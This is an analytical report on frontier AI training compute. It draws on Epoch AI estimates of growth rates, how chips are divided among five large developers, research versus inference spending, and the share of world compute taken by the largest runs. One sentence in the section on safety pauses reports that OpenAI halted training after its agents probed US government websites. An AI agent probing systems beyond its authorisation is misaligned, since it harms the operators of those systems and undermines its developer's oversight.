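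The 5× figure therefore describes past models and does not measure growth in 2026. If the largest run had kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Someone may have trained such a model, but no published estimate confirms it. Even a few new estimates would not settle the recent growth rate. Epoch AI's fit to notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024 gave 4.4× a year, with an interval from 1.5× to 11.8×.

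### Smaller runs and later runs

A new flagship model can use less training compute than the one before it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that this very likely happened with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. The explanation involves post-training, the stages of training that follow pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection.

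Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. In late 2024, they showed with reasoning models that more reinforcement learning in post-training could improve results a lot. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training performs as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of newer post-training.

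OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments, more training tasks and more time. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and Anthropic's models had been better at coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the final training run probably shrank while total research compute grew.

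It is hard to say how much the run shrank. In its list of large models, Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But at Grok 4's estimated cost per operation, the $200 million in the illustration would buy about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times as much.

Like GPT-5, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. Growth of 5× a year would have produced a 56-fold increase over that period. The models with the most training compute were often not the best. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was larger than most but did not clearly outperform its competitors.

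This exposes a weakness in how Epoch AI selects models for the trend. A model is included only if it is among the five largest at release. If developers all switched to smaller runs, most of their new models would not qualify, so the fitted line and its 5× figure could stay the same for some time after growth had stopped.

Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs, partly because reinforcement learning would soon take up so much of training compute that scaling it further would noticeably raise the total. It predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but Epoch AI didn't report the model's training compute in its overview from that month or its November dashboard.

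Safety concerns also delayed training in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning in August and a hold on the company's largest planned run until 28 August. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. A developer can use its chips for other work during such a pause, so a late model isn't evidence of a chip shortage. These pauses have little effect on the trend unless they last much longer. A model released two months late falls about 24% below a trend of 5× growth a year, which is well within the error of most estimates.

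### What the figures leave out

Before training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta trained many small models, using 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP each, to decide how large it should be. The figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP covers only the final run. Failed runs and undisclosed models are also missing from the data. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) adds that even released models enter the data late, since training ends some time before publication. These omissions affect the estimated growth rate only if their size relative to the final run changes, as it probably did with GPT-5.

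Epoch AI has changed how it records post-training. Its 2024 *Epoch Database Guide* defined training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model. The later documentation records fine-tuning in a separate column and defines it as a distinct phase that starts from a pretrained model, which could include reinforcement learning. The change made almost no difference when post-training was 1% of the total, but it matters more now. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported that xAI used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If a developer uses as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, leaving out the reinforcement learning halves the estimate.

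The compute used for reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate from outside. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter, and learning from that token takes about 6 more. The total depends on how many tokens the model generates and how many of its attempts the developer discards, and companies rarely publish either number.

When a model trains on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote, Epoch AI points out that it isn't clear whether its total should include the compute used to train that other model. Suppose a model with a trillion active parameters writes a trillion tokens to train a smaller model. Generating them takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 5% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, but training the large model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If several small models learn from the same large one, adding its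 training compute to each of their totals would count it several times.

Epoch AI counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training on H100s at the same utilisation therefore doubles its measured training compute without using more chips or training for longer. The switch does not change total AI compute measured in H100e.

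## How the industry's compute is divided between companies and uses

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e, of which 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on how long companies took to install new chips. A developer can train only on the capacity it controls, and it needs most of that for experiments and serving users.

### The five largest users

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers the five developers that Epoch AI believes had the most compute in 2025 and 2026. All five are American, mainly because Epoch AI knows the US industry better. The estimates include chips the developers rent, but not chips that a parent company rents out or uses elsewhere in its business.

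Developers rarely disclose which chips they use, so Epoch AI builds a Monte Carlo model for each developer. Epoch sets a range for every uncertain input, draws random values from those ranges many times, and reports the median result with a 90% interval. The table combines the estimates for the end of 2025 with rougher ones for the end of 2024. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX.

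| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5× | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8× | 10% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7× | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0× | 6% |
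| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.0× | 4% |
| All five | 1,466,000 | 6,127,000 | | 4.2× | 38% |

The five together had about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the 16 million in operation if chips take three months to install. If chips take six months, 12 million were in operation and the five had about 5.6 million of them, or 47%. The five's total is lower in this case because Epoch AI derives the figures for DeepMind and Meta from the chips their parent companies own, assuming a delay of about three months, and a longer delay lowers both figures. Without this adjustment, the share would be 51%. The 47% share fits Epoch AI's May 2026 conclusion that the five probably had less than half of the world's AI compute.

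The figure of 12 million may be too low, because it assumes that every chip waits equally long. Epoch AI points out that some chips may start running at once while others sit in storage. For example, if the stock triples annually and every chip waits eight months, 9.6 million of 20 million H100e sold would be running. If a third start immediately and the rest wait a year, the average wait is the same, but about 11.1 million would be running.

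The five developers' compute grew faster than the industry's in 2025. The total stock of chips sold roughly tripled, and the five developers' share of it rose from about 22% to 31%. The growth figures for DeepMind and Meta are weak evidence, because Epoch AI had to guess how much of each parent company's compute went to frontier AI in 2024. But the compute of the other three developers alone grew 4.4×.

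### From OpenAI's power use to its chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its total compute over several years. It reported the totals as electrical power. Capacity was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW a year later, and OpenAI estimated that it had reached 1.9 GW by the end of 2025.

Newer chips do more computing per watt, so converting power into H100e requires knowing which chips OpenAI used. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts, and adds about 14% for other computing equipment. A megawatt then supports about 690 H100s, or about 480 of the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems. Each of those Blackwell chips is 2.53 times as fast as an H100, so the 480 provide about 1,210 H100e.

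OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the chips stay in OpenAI's fleet, and that the power OpenAI adds each year goes to the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold about three months earlier. For example, if Nvidia sold a million H100s needing 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s needing 1,000 watts each, H100s would account for 60% of the added power.

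This method gives 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, followed by the two figures in the table. OpenAI's power roughly tripled each year, but its computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year, for a total increase of about 17-fold in two years. The 1.3 GW added in 2025 provided about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 640 for the fleet OpenAI had at the start of that year.

Rounding makes OpenAI's growth in power less certain for 2024 than for 2025. A reported 0.2 GW could be from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so OpenAI's power may have grown by 2.2× to 4.3× in 2024. The same calculation gives 2.8× to 3.5× for 2025. OpenAI also didn't say whether its figures cover only computing equipment or whole buildings, including cooling. Epoch AI thinks it is 90% likely that they cover only the equipment. If they cover whole buildings, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025.

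OpenAI's cloud bills are one way to check these results. According to media reports, OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals to estimate OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of each year, then divides that rate by the price of renting an H100e.

| Date | Estimate from power (H100e) | Estimate from spending (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
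| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.24–2.17 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The estimates for 2025 are only 6% apart, though this is partly luck, given how wide the intervals are. For 2024, the estimate from spending is about a third higher than the estimate from power. When spending is growing this fast, a yearly total is a poor guide to the rate of spending at the end of the year. If OpenAI's spending grew smoothly from 2024 to 2025, it had reached about $10.2 billion a year by the end of 2024, enough to rent 506,000 H100e at $2.30 an hour each. If more of the growth came late in 2025, the rate at the end of 2024 was lower. A rate of $7.7 billion a year would be enough to rent 384,000 H100e at the same price, which matches the estimate from power.

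The 2024 total is also partly an assumption. It equals the sum of Epoch AI's figures for training ($3 billion), inference ($1.8 billion) and research ($2 billion). The press had reported $1 billion for research, after OpenAI spread the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure. The numbers came from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch AI prefers the estimate based on power because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity for the dates in question.

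### The other four developers

The main evidence for Anthropic's compute is a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, sent to its own investors, estimating that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this capacity powered Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide fewer H100e per megawatt than the Nvidia and Google chips in the rest of the fleet. An average of 865 H100e per megawatt gives an estimate of 1.19 million H100e.

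Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, although the 1.4 GW estimate of its power is about 74% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have paid less for its chips or added much of its capacity late in the year. The size of Amazon's data centres supports the 1.4 GW estimate. Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Anthropic probably also used a large site in Mississippi. It also rented many Nvidia and Google chips.

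SpaceXAI's compute is easier to estimate, because most of its chips are in two data centres that SpaceX has described in detail. Colossus 1 and the first phase of Colossus 2 had about 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for other sites and rented chips, which brings the total to about 615,000, though Epoch AI's documentation also gives a total of 635,000.

For DeepMind, the problem is how Google divides its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 3.42 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. Google has disclosed that about half of its compute served Google Cloud, which rents out chips but also runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models used 35% of the Cloud half, and that DeepMind's research and consumer products used 57% of the other half:

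3.42 million × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million H100e

Both percentages are largely guesses, with some indirect evidence behind them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that is mostly shared AI research. That is close to OpenAI's total research and development (R&D) expenses of $19 billion, and Google gets its computing more cheaply. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind used about 1 million H100e for research alone. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that training at DeepMind took about 40% of Google's compute. But if Cloud took half, that would leave only 10% for Gemini's consumer users, search, advertising and everything else. Epoch AI considers anything from a third to two-thirds of Google's compute plausible for DeepMind.

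Meta's split is just as uncertain. In early 2025, Meta said most of its capex for the year would go to its core business, not to generative AI. Most of its AI chips may still have gone to generative AI, because the core business also needs things other than AI chips. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of capex goes to AI and 51% of the total goes to the core business. The core business's share includes the 30% not spent on AI, which leaves 21% of capex, or 30% of the AI spending, for the core business's AI systems.

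Analysts estimated in mid-2025 that 50% to 60% of Meta's chips ran recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads each user sees. Meta then made frontier AI a much higher priority and began hiring top researchers at great expense. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs had 52% of Meta's operating compute at the end of 2025, but it gives a range of 33% to 81% and calls the estimate "pretty rough".

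Most of the uncertainty in the combined share comes from these two splits. The five developers would have 32% of the 16 million H100e in operation if DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs were both at the bottom of their intervals, and 48% if both were at the top.

### Models that cloud companies host

Customers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Epoch AI follows each developer's accounts when deciding whether to count the chips that run these services.

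Anthropic pays for the computing behind the services it sells through cloud companies and books all the revenue, so the estimate of its compute includes the chips those services use. Cloud companies received $360 million as their share of this revenue in 2025. From that, Epoch AI infers that the services brought in roughly $1 billion and used about 10% of Anthropic's compute.

OpenAI didn't pay for the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models. It booked only 20% of the revenue before 2026 and has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI therefore probably excludes these chips, which may equal as much as 25% of OpenAI's own compute.

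Adding 25% to OpenAI's compute raises the five developers' share of operating capacity from 38% to 41%, while leaving out Anthropic's hosted services lowers that share by less than one percentage point. It makes more sense to leave hosted services out of comparisons with training, because a developer may be unable to train on those chips.

### What the rest of the capacity does

If 16 million H100e were in operation, about 10 million of them were outside the five developers. Epoch AI hasn't published a full breakdown of how these were used, but its estimates for Google and Meta cover part of it. Google used about 0.7 million H100e internally outside DeepMind, and Meta used about 0.8 million for its core business. Together that is about a tenth of all operating capacity, roughly as much as DeepMind had.

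Much of this capacity probably runs recommender systems. Meta's recommender systems are large transformers, the same type of network as a language model. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 30% rise in the time people spent watching videos on Instagram. Since Meta earns over $200 billion a year from advertising, even a small improvement in recommendations can justify the cost of many chips. Google has an advertising business of similar size and also uses AI in search, translation, maps and self-driving cars.

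Google Cloud's customers used about another 1.1 million H100e, including chips rented to Anthropic, which are already counted above. Most of the remaining capacity belongs to other cloud companies and to Chinese companies, whose holdings appear in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its users are probably smaller developers of language models and services that run open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download. Epoch AI also lists image and sound generation, biology and robotics among the likely uses. Microsoft and Amazon also develop large models, but Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute they use for this.

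Frontier developers cannot easily take over this capacity, because much of it is under long contracts, but they do rent some of it. By mid-2026, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e, of which about 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI after Anthropic rented Colossus 1. SpaceX also agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100e, from October 2026. Such deals increase one developer's share without increasing the world total.

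### Research and inference

OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $6.8 billion compute budget on R&D in 2024, or 74%, and the rest on inference. In 2025, it split its compute spending about evenly between the two. The R&D share fell because people used OpenAI's products far more. R&D compute spending still grew to about $8 billion, and by the end of the year OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 900,000 H100 GPUs available for it.

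Anthropic's division moved the other way. The company made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026, ahead of a planned stock-market listing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, compute is its biggest expense. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* combined figures from the filing with its own estimates to divide the spending by use:

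| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Internal use includes work that Claude, Anthropic's model, does for the company's staff, so not all of the 66% is research in the usual sense. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides to divide it. It reports that customers wanted more than it could supply, so their small share probably reflects both cheaper inference and a choice to reserve chips for research.

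Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about 3× a year. Both rates are in dollars, and a dollar buys more computing each year. Anthropic's filing gives neither gigawatts nor a breakdown by chip type, so its spending is difficult to convert into H100e.

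The filing also lists contracts for future capacity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic also intends to set up its own data centres. Tom's Hardware adds up the contracts named in the filing and gets about $800 billion. Such sums mix firm commitments with spending that may never happen, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* points out about a similar total.

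SpaceX's prospectus suggests that research used most of SpaceXAI's new compute in 2025. Infrastructure and cloud-computing expenses rose that year by $1.44 billion for R&D and by $0.41 billion for serving users. These figures are only a rough guide, because they also cover the social network X and leave out the depreciation of SpaceX's own chips.

### Experiments and final runs

Only a small part of R&D compute goes into the final runs that produce released models. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 with the cost of training the models it released or announced from the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. The window for releases is later because models come out some time after training. Final runs cost about $500 million, roughly 10% of R&D compute spending and 7% of all compute spending.

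GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that sum. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of these ranges give about $390 million. For other models, such as GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, Epoch AI started from estimates of training compute, some of which are very uncertain. The estimate for Sora Turbo ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. But even if final training runs cost twice as much as estimated, they would make up only a fifth of R&D compute spending.

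The rest went to experiments and other research. OpenAI's own "training" category must include much of this work, since that category came to $3 billion, about six times the cost of the final runs.

MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers whose prospectuses Denain and Wu studied, had much smaller R&D compute budgets, of $141 million and $216 million respectively over a year. Final training runs took 23% of MiniMax's budget and 12% of Z.ai's. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimated at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%.

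Three companies are too few to tell whether companies behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs. They might, because they can copy methods that others have already tested, but MiniMax fits this idea and Z.ai doesn't.

All these percentages measure spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often, for example between runs or after failures. If final runs receive 10% of the spending and experiments achieve half their utilisation, final runs perform 18% of the operations.

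The GPT-4.5 run took a much larger share of OpenAI's chips while it lasted than of its yearly budget. OpenAI probably trained the model between May and September 2024, when it had very roughly 200,000 H100e, judging by its totals at the ends of 2023 and 2024. A run on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s would have occupied 20% to 50% of that capacity. Chip makers had sold perhaps 3.4 million H100e worldwide by then, so the run used about 1% to 3% of that total.

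## Comparing the two growth rates

Dividing 5× by 2.5× suggests that the largest training runs double their share of the world's AI compute every year. But training compute also grows when runs get longer, and the 2.5× figure covers newly sold chips, not the whole installed stock. The training trend also starts in 2020, while the sales trend starts in 2024, after the surge of 2023.

### Breaking training compute into factors

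The capacity behind a run can be written as a share of the world's installed stock, so the formula for training compute becomes

training compute = installed stock × run share × utilisation × duration

with the stock in FLOP/s and the duration in seconds. Because the four factors multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too. If the stock doubles, the run share rises 1.5×, runs get 1.4× longer and utilisation stays the same, training compute grows 2 × 1.5 × 1.4 = 4.2×. There is no published series for the run share, but its growth follows from the other rates:

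growth of run share = growth of training compute ÷ (growth of stock × growth of utilisation × growth of duration)

Epoch AI estimated the growth in training duration from 38 language models released since 2020 that ranked among the five largest at release and had an estimate of training time. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these times gives growth of 1.4× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. Epoch AI expects this growth to end around 2027, when runs reach the longest duration that makes economic sense.

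If utilisation hasn't changed, the computing capacity behind a frontier run has grown about 3.6× a year (5 divided by 1.4). Dividing this rate by the growth rate of total AI compute gives the growth rate of the run share. The table's results are arithmetic on Epoch AI's rates, not estimates that Epoch AI has published. The last column assumes that utilisation also rose 1.1× a year.

| Growth of total AI compute | What the rate describes | Growth of run share | Growth of run share if utilisation rose 1.1× |
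|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | installed Nvidia chips since 2019 | 1.55× | 1.41× |
| 2.5× | quarterly sales since 2024 | 1.43× | 1.30× |
| 3× | installed stock in 2025 | 1.19× | 1.08× |

Over five years, the run share grows ninefold at 1.55× a year but only 2.4-fold at 1.19× a year.

The 2.3× rate best matches the period of the training trend, but it comes from Epoch AI's older series, which covers only Nvidia, and newer data suggest that the stock grew faster than that after 2022. If so, the run share rose by less than 1.55× a year. The 3× rate is a better estimate of the stock's recent growth, but using it with the 5× trend assumes that training compute kept growing 5× in 2025, and there are few reliable estimates for that year.

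The 2.5× rate describes sales, but the stock was already growing at a similar rate, 2.6× in the year to mid-2026. A 1.4× yearly rise in the run share is therefore reasonable for the near future, but only if training compute still grows 5× a year.

The training trend is also very uncertain, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. If the errors in the two trends are independent, the capacity behind a run grew between about 2.9× and 4.4× a year. With the stock growing 3×, a run's share of it could have fallen slightly in 2025 or risen by almost half. With the stock growing 2.3×, that share rose by at least 25% a year. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because these ranges treat the stock's growth as exact.

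Run share can rise without developers devoting a larger fraction of their own chips to each run. OpenAI's compute grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI points out is close to the growth of training compute. It is fairer to compare OpenAI's growth with the 3.6× growth in the capacity behind a run, since both are capacities. At these rates, OpenAI could have kept its runs on the industry's trend while using a slightly smaller fraction of its chips for each one. Its share of the world's chips was rising fast enough to account for the whole increase in run share.

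### Utilisation and number formats

Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models, and they suggest growth of 1.1× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0× to 1.2×. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so even if this trend is real, it cannot last as long as growth in the number of chips could.

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training doubles measured training compute on the same chips, so someone who overlooked the switch would conclude that the training run's share of total compute had doubled.

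A single doubling spread over five years adds a factor of about 1.15 a year. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the 16-bit performance of leading company-owned AI systems grew 2.7× a year, while performance in each system's fastest format grew 3.0× a year. This suggests that newer formats could have added a factor of roughly 1.1 a year to training compute if developers had adopted them as soon as their chips allowed.

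If utilisation and number formats each contributed 1.1× a year, the capacity behind a run grew only about 3.0× a year. The run share would then have risen about 1.3× a year against the older Nvidia series and hardly at all in 2025. Developers rarely disclose the format they use, which makes this correction unreliable. But both adjustments lower the estimated growth of the run share, so the 1.55×, 1.43× and 1.19× in the table are more likely too high than too low.

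### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Epoch AI has also estimated the growth of a run's hardware directly, in the study that divides the growth in training compute between more chips, better chips and longer runs. It started with models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest at release, and excluded those fine-tuned from an existing model, which left 63. It fitted a separate exponential trend to each factor, using the models for which it had the necessary data.

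| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |

For the speed of a chip, Epoch AI used the number format of the actual run if it knew it, and otherwise the most likely one. The shares come from logarithms, because the logarithms of factors that multiply can be added. For the number of chips, the calculation is

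log(1.69) ÷ [log(1.69) + log(1.41) + log(1.53)] ≈ 0.41

Epoch AI's published figure is 40% because it repeated the calculation on many random samples of the models and took the median.

The three trends multiply to 3.65× a year, less than the 4.17× that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data, since many models lack a figure for at least one factor. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27× a year, close to the direct measurement. Rising utilisation could also explain part of the difference, since 3.65 × 1.1 is about 4.0.

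The results don't depend much on which models are included. Starting in 2017 or 2019 instead of 2018 changes little, except that chip speed grows 1.6× a year from 2017. When Epoch AI used only the five largest models at release, the share due to more chips rose from 40% to 48%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chip speed rises in steps as new generations arrive, but a statistical model that included these steps gave a similar growth rate.

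These trends imply that the capacity behind a run grew much more slowly than the 3.6× a year above. The number of chips grew 1.69× a year and the performance of each chip 1.41×, which together give about 2.4×. Dividing the directly measured 4.17× by 1.53 gives 2.7×. If the installed stock grew 2.3× a year, the share of it used by a run rose by 4% to 19% a year, rather than 55%.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. The 5× trend covers the five largest language models at release since 2020, while the decomposition covers the ten largest models of any kind since 2018. Training runs also lengthen faster in the decomposition, at 1.53× a year instead of 1.4×. The estimate based on the 5× trend is more relevant to frontier language models, but the lower result is a good reason to treat 3.6× as approximate.

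Better chips do little to raise a training run's share of the world's AI compute, because they also raise the total. They increase the share only if the run uses chips faster than the installed average, which is common at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per chip grew 1.6× a year in the leading systems, while the 16-bit speed of AI chips in general grew 1.38× a year. Most of the increase in share must therefore come from developers using a larger fraction of the world's chips.

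Spending data lead to a similar conclusion. According to Epoch AI, the cost of a frontier training run grows 3.5× a year, and a dollar buys 1.49× as much chip performance each year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2×, close to the measured growth of training compute. Dividing the industry's 2.5× growth in new capacity by 1.49 implies that its spending on AI chips grows about 1.7× a year. The cost of a run relative to the industry's chip spending therefore roughly doubles each year, and longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 of that increase. These comparisons are approximate because the price trend begins in 2023 and the training trend in 2020.

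### The largest data centre as a check

Data centre capacity provides a check on these results that does not rely on estimates of training compute. Epoch AI tracks the computing capacity of large AI sites, mostly by using satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate how much power each site can supply. It then converts the power into H100e using the efficiency of the chips each company probably uses. If developers train their largest models at the largest sites, the capacity of those sites should grow about as fast as the capacity used to train the models.

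The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year. That is close to the 3.6× calculated from the training trend, but the estimate rests on only ten observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sites' capacities and opening dates within plausible limits, most of the results fell between 2.3× and 5.1× a year. At 2.3× a year, the largest site would have grown more slowly than the world's total installed AI compute.

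The sizes of the largest sites give a rough idea of how the largest site's share of total compute has changed. In September 2024, the largest site was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI's January table implies that companies had bought about 4.5 million H100e by then, so Colossus 1 had about 2.2% of the total. By November 2026, the largest site was Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100e. If the total was 33 million in mid-2026 and kept growing 2.6× a year, it reached about 45 million by November, and Colossus 2 had about 3.3% of it. So the largest site's share grew about 1.2× a year, which agrees with the lowest of the three estimates for the run share.

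This increase may soon reverse. Epoch AI expects no site with much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projects that Google's Goodnight site will reach 2.0 million H100e in October 2027, a site in Cedar Rapids 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion 3.7 million in January 2028. If the world's stock grows 2.5× a year, Colossus 2's share will fall to about 1.5% before the first of these sites is ready. Hyperion would have about 2.8% of the total in January 2028, less than Colossus 2's share in November 2026.

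If every run had to fit on one site, then once a run filled Colossus 2, the number of chips in the largest run could grow little for about a year. But a site's capacity may be quite different from the size of the largest run. Colossus 2 has several users, including SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so a single run is unlikely to occupy all of it. Developers also use large sites for experiments and for serving customers.

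Training across several sites weakens the check even more, because a run can then be larger than any one site. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the Abilene site that Oracle provides for OpenAI to reach 1.0 million H100e in November, and a Microsoft site in Atlanta that OpenAI also uses to have 740,000. A run that used both sites in full would have more capacity than Colossus 2. The number of chips OpenAI could spare and connect would then limit the size of the run.

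It isn't clear how common such runs are. Epoch AI's data-centre analysis describes networks that join several campuses into one training cluster as uncommon and demonstrated only below the frontier. But Epoch AI's analysis of run lengths lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 among the models trained on multiple clusters. Both can be true if those clusters were on the same campus. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, and the largest site in its data had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024. If OpenAI used more than 80,000, it probably needed more than one site.

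### A longer series of supercomputers

The data-centre record covers only about two years, but Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, counting each campus as a separate system. They fitted a trend to the 57 systems that ranked among the ten most powerful when they started operating. Performance grew 2.5× a year (90% interval 2.4× to 2.7×), about half from more chips and half from better ones.

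This rate equals the growth in quarterly chip sales only by coincidence. The supercomputer trend describes individual large systems, measures 16-bit performance and includes government and university machines, which grew more slowly. For company systems measured in their fastest format, the rate is 3.0× a year. That estimate is a better match for Epoch AI's data-centre record, whose 3.3× growth is well within the estimate's margin of error.

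Pilz and colleagues also estimated how much performance the largest training runs needed, by dividing each run's training compute by its duration and assuming 40% utilisation. The required performance grew 3.4× a year, slightly faster than the 3.0× for the leading company systems, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The 3.4× figure gives only limited support to the 3.6× calculated above, because both use Epoch AI's data on training compute and run length.

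They found that throughout the period, the leading company systems had about ten times the performance that the largest runs needed. This would have left developers room to enlarge runs faster than they built bigger sites. The true margin was probably smaller, because the comparison uses each system's fastest number format. An H100's peak performance is twice as high in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so for a 16-bit run on H100s, a ratio of ten means the system had only five times as many chips as the run needed. The dataset also includes only about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. GPT-4.5 may have had no such margin, if OpenAI really used close to 100,000 H100s in the summer of 2024.

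## Calculating how long training can outgrow the total

How long training can outgrow the total depends on the run share of today's largest run, the highest run share that is possible (the ceiling), and how fast the share is growing:

years left = log(ceiling ÷ current run share) ÷ log(yearly growth of run share)

Suppose the largest training run uses 2% of the world's AI compute and could use at most 16%. Its share can then grow eightfold, which takes three years if the share doubles every year and just over six if it grows 1.4× a year.

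### Grok 4's share of the world's compute

Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate, can serve as the starting point. Suppose the run lasted 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, at 35% utilisation and in 16-bit arithmetic. Dividing Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute by the operations one H100 would do in that time gives the number of chips:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 186,000 H100s

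The quarterly sales in Epoch AI's January 2026 table add up to 6.9 million H100e by the end of 2024. If chips take three months to install, that was the operating stock at the end of March 2025, and the run used 2.7% of it. If installation takes six months, 5.0 million H100e were operating, and the run used 3.7% of them. Counting every chip sold by the end of March, installed or not, gives 9.6 million H100e and a share of 1.9%.

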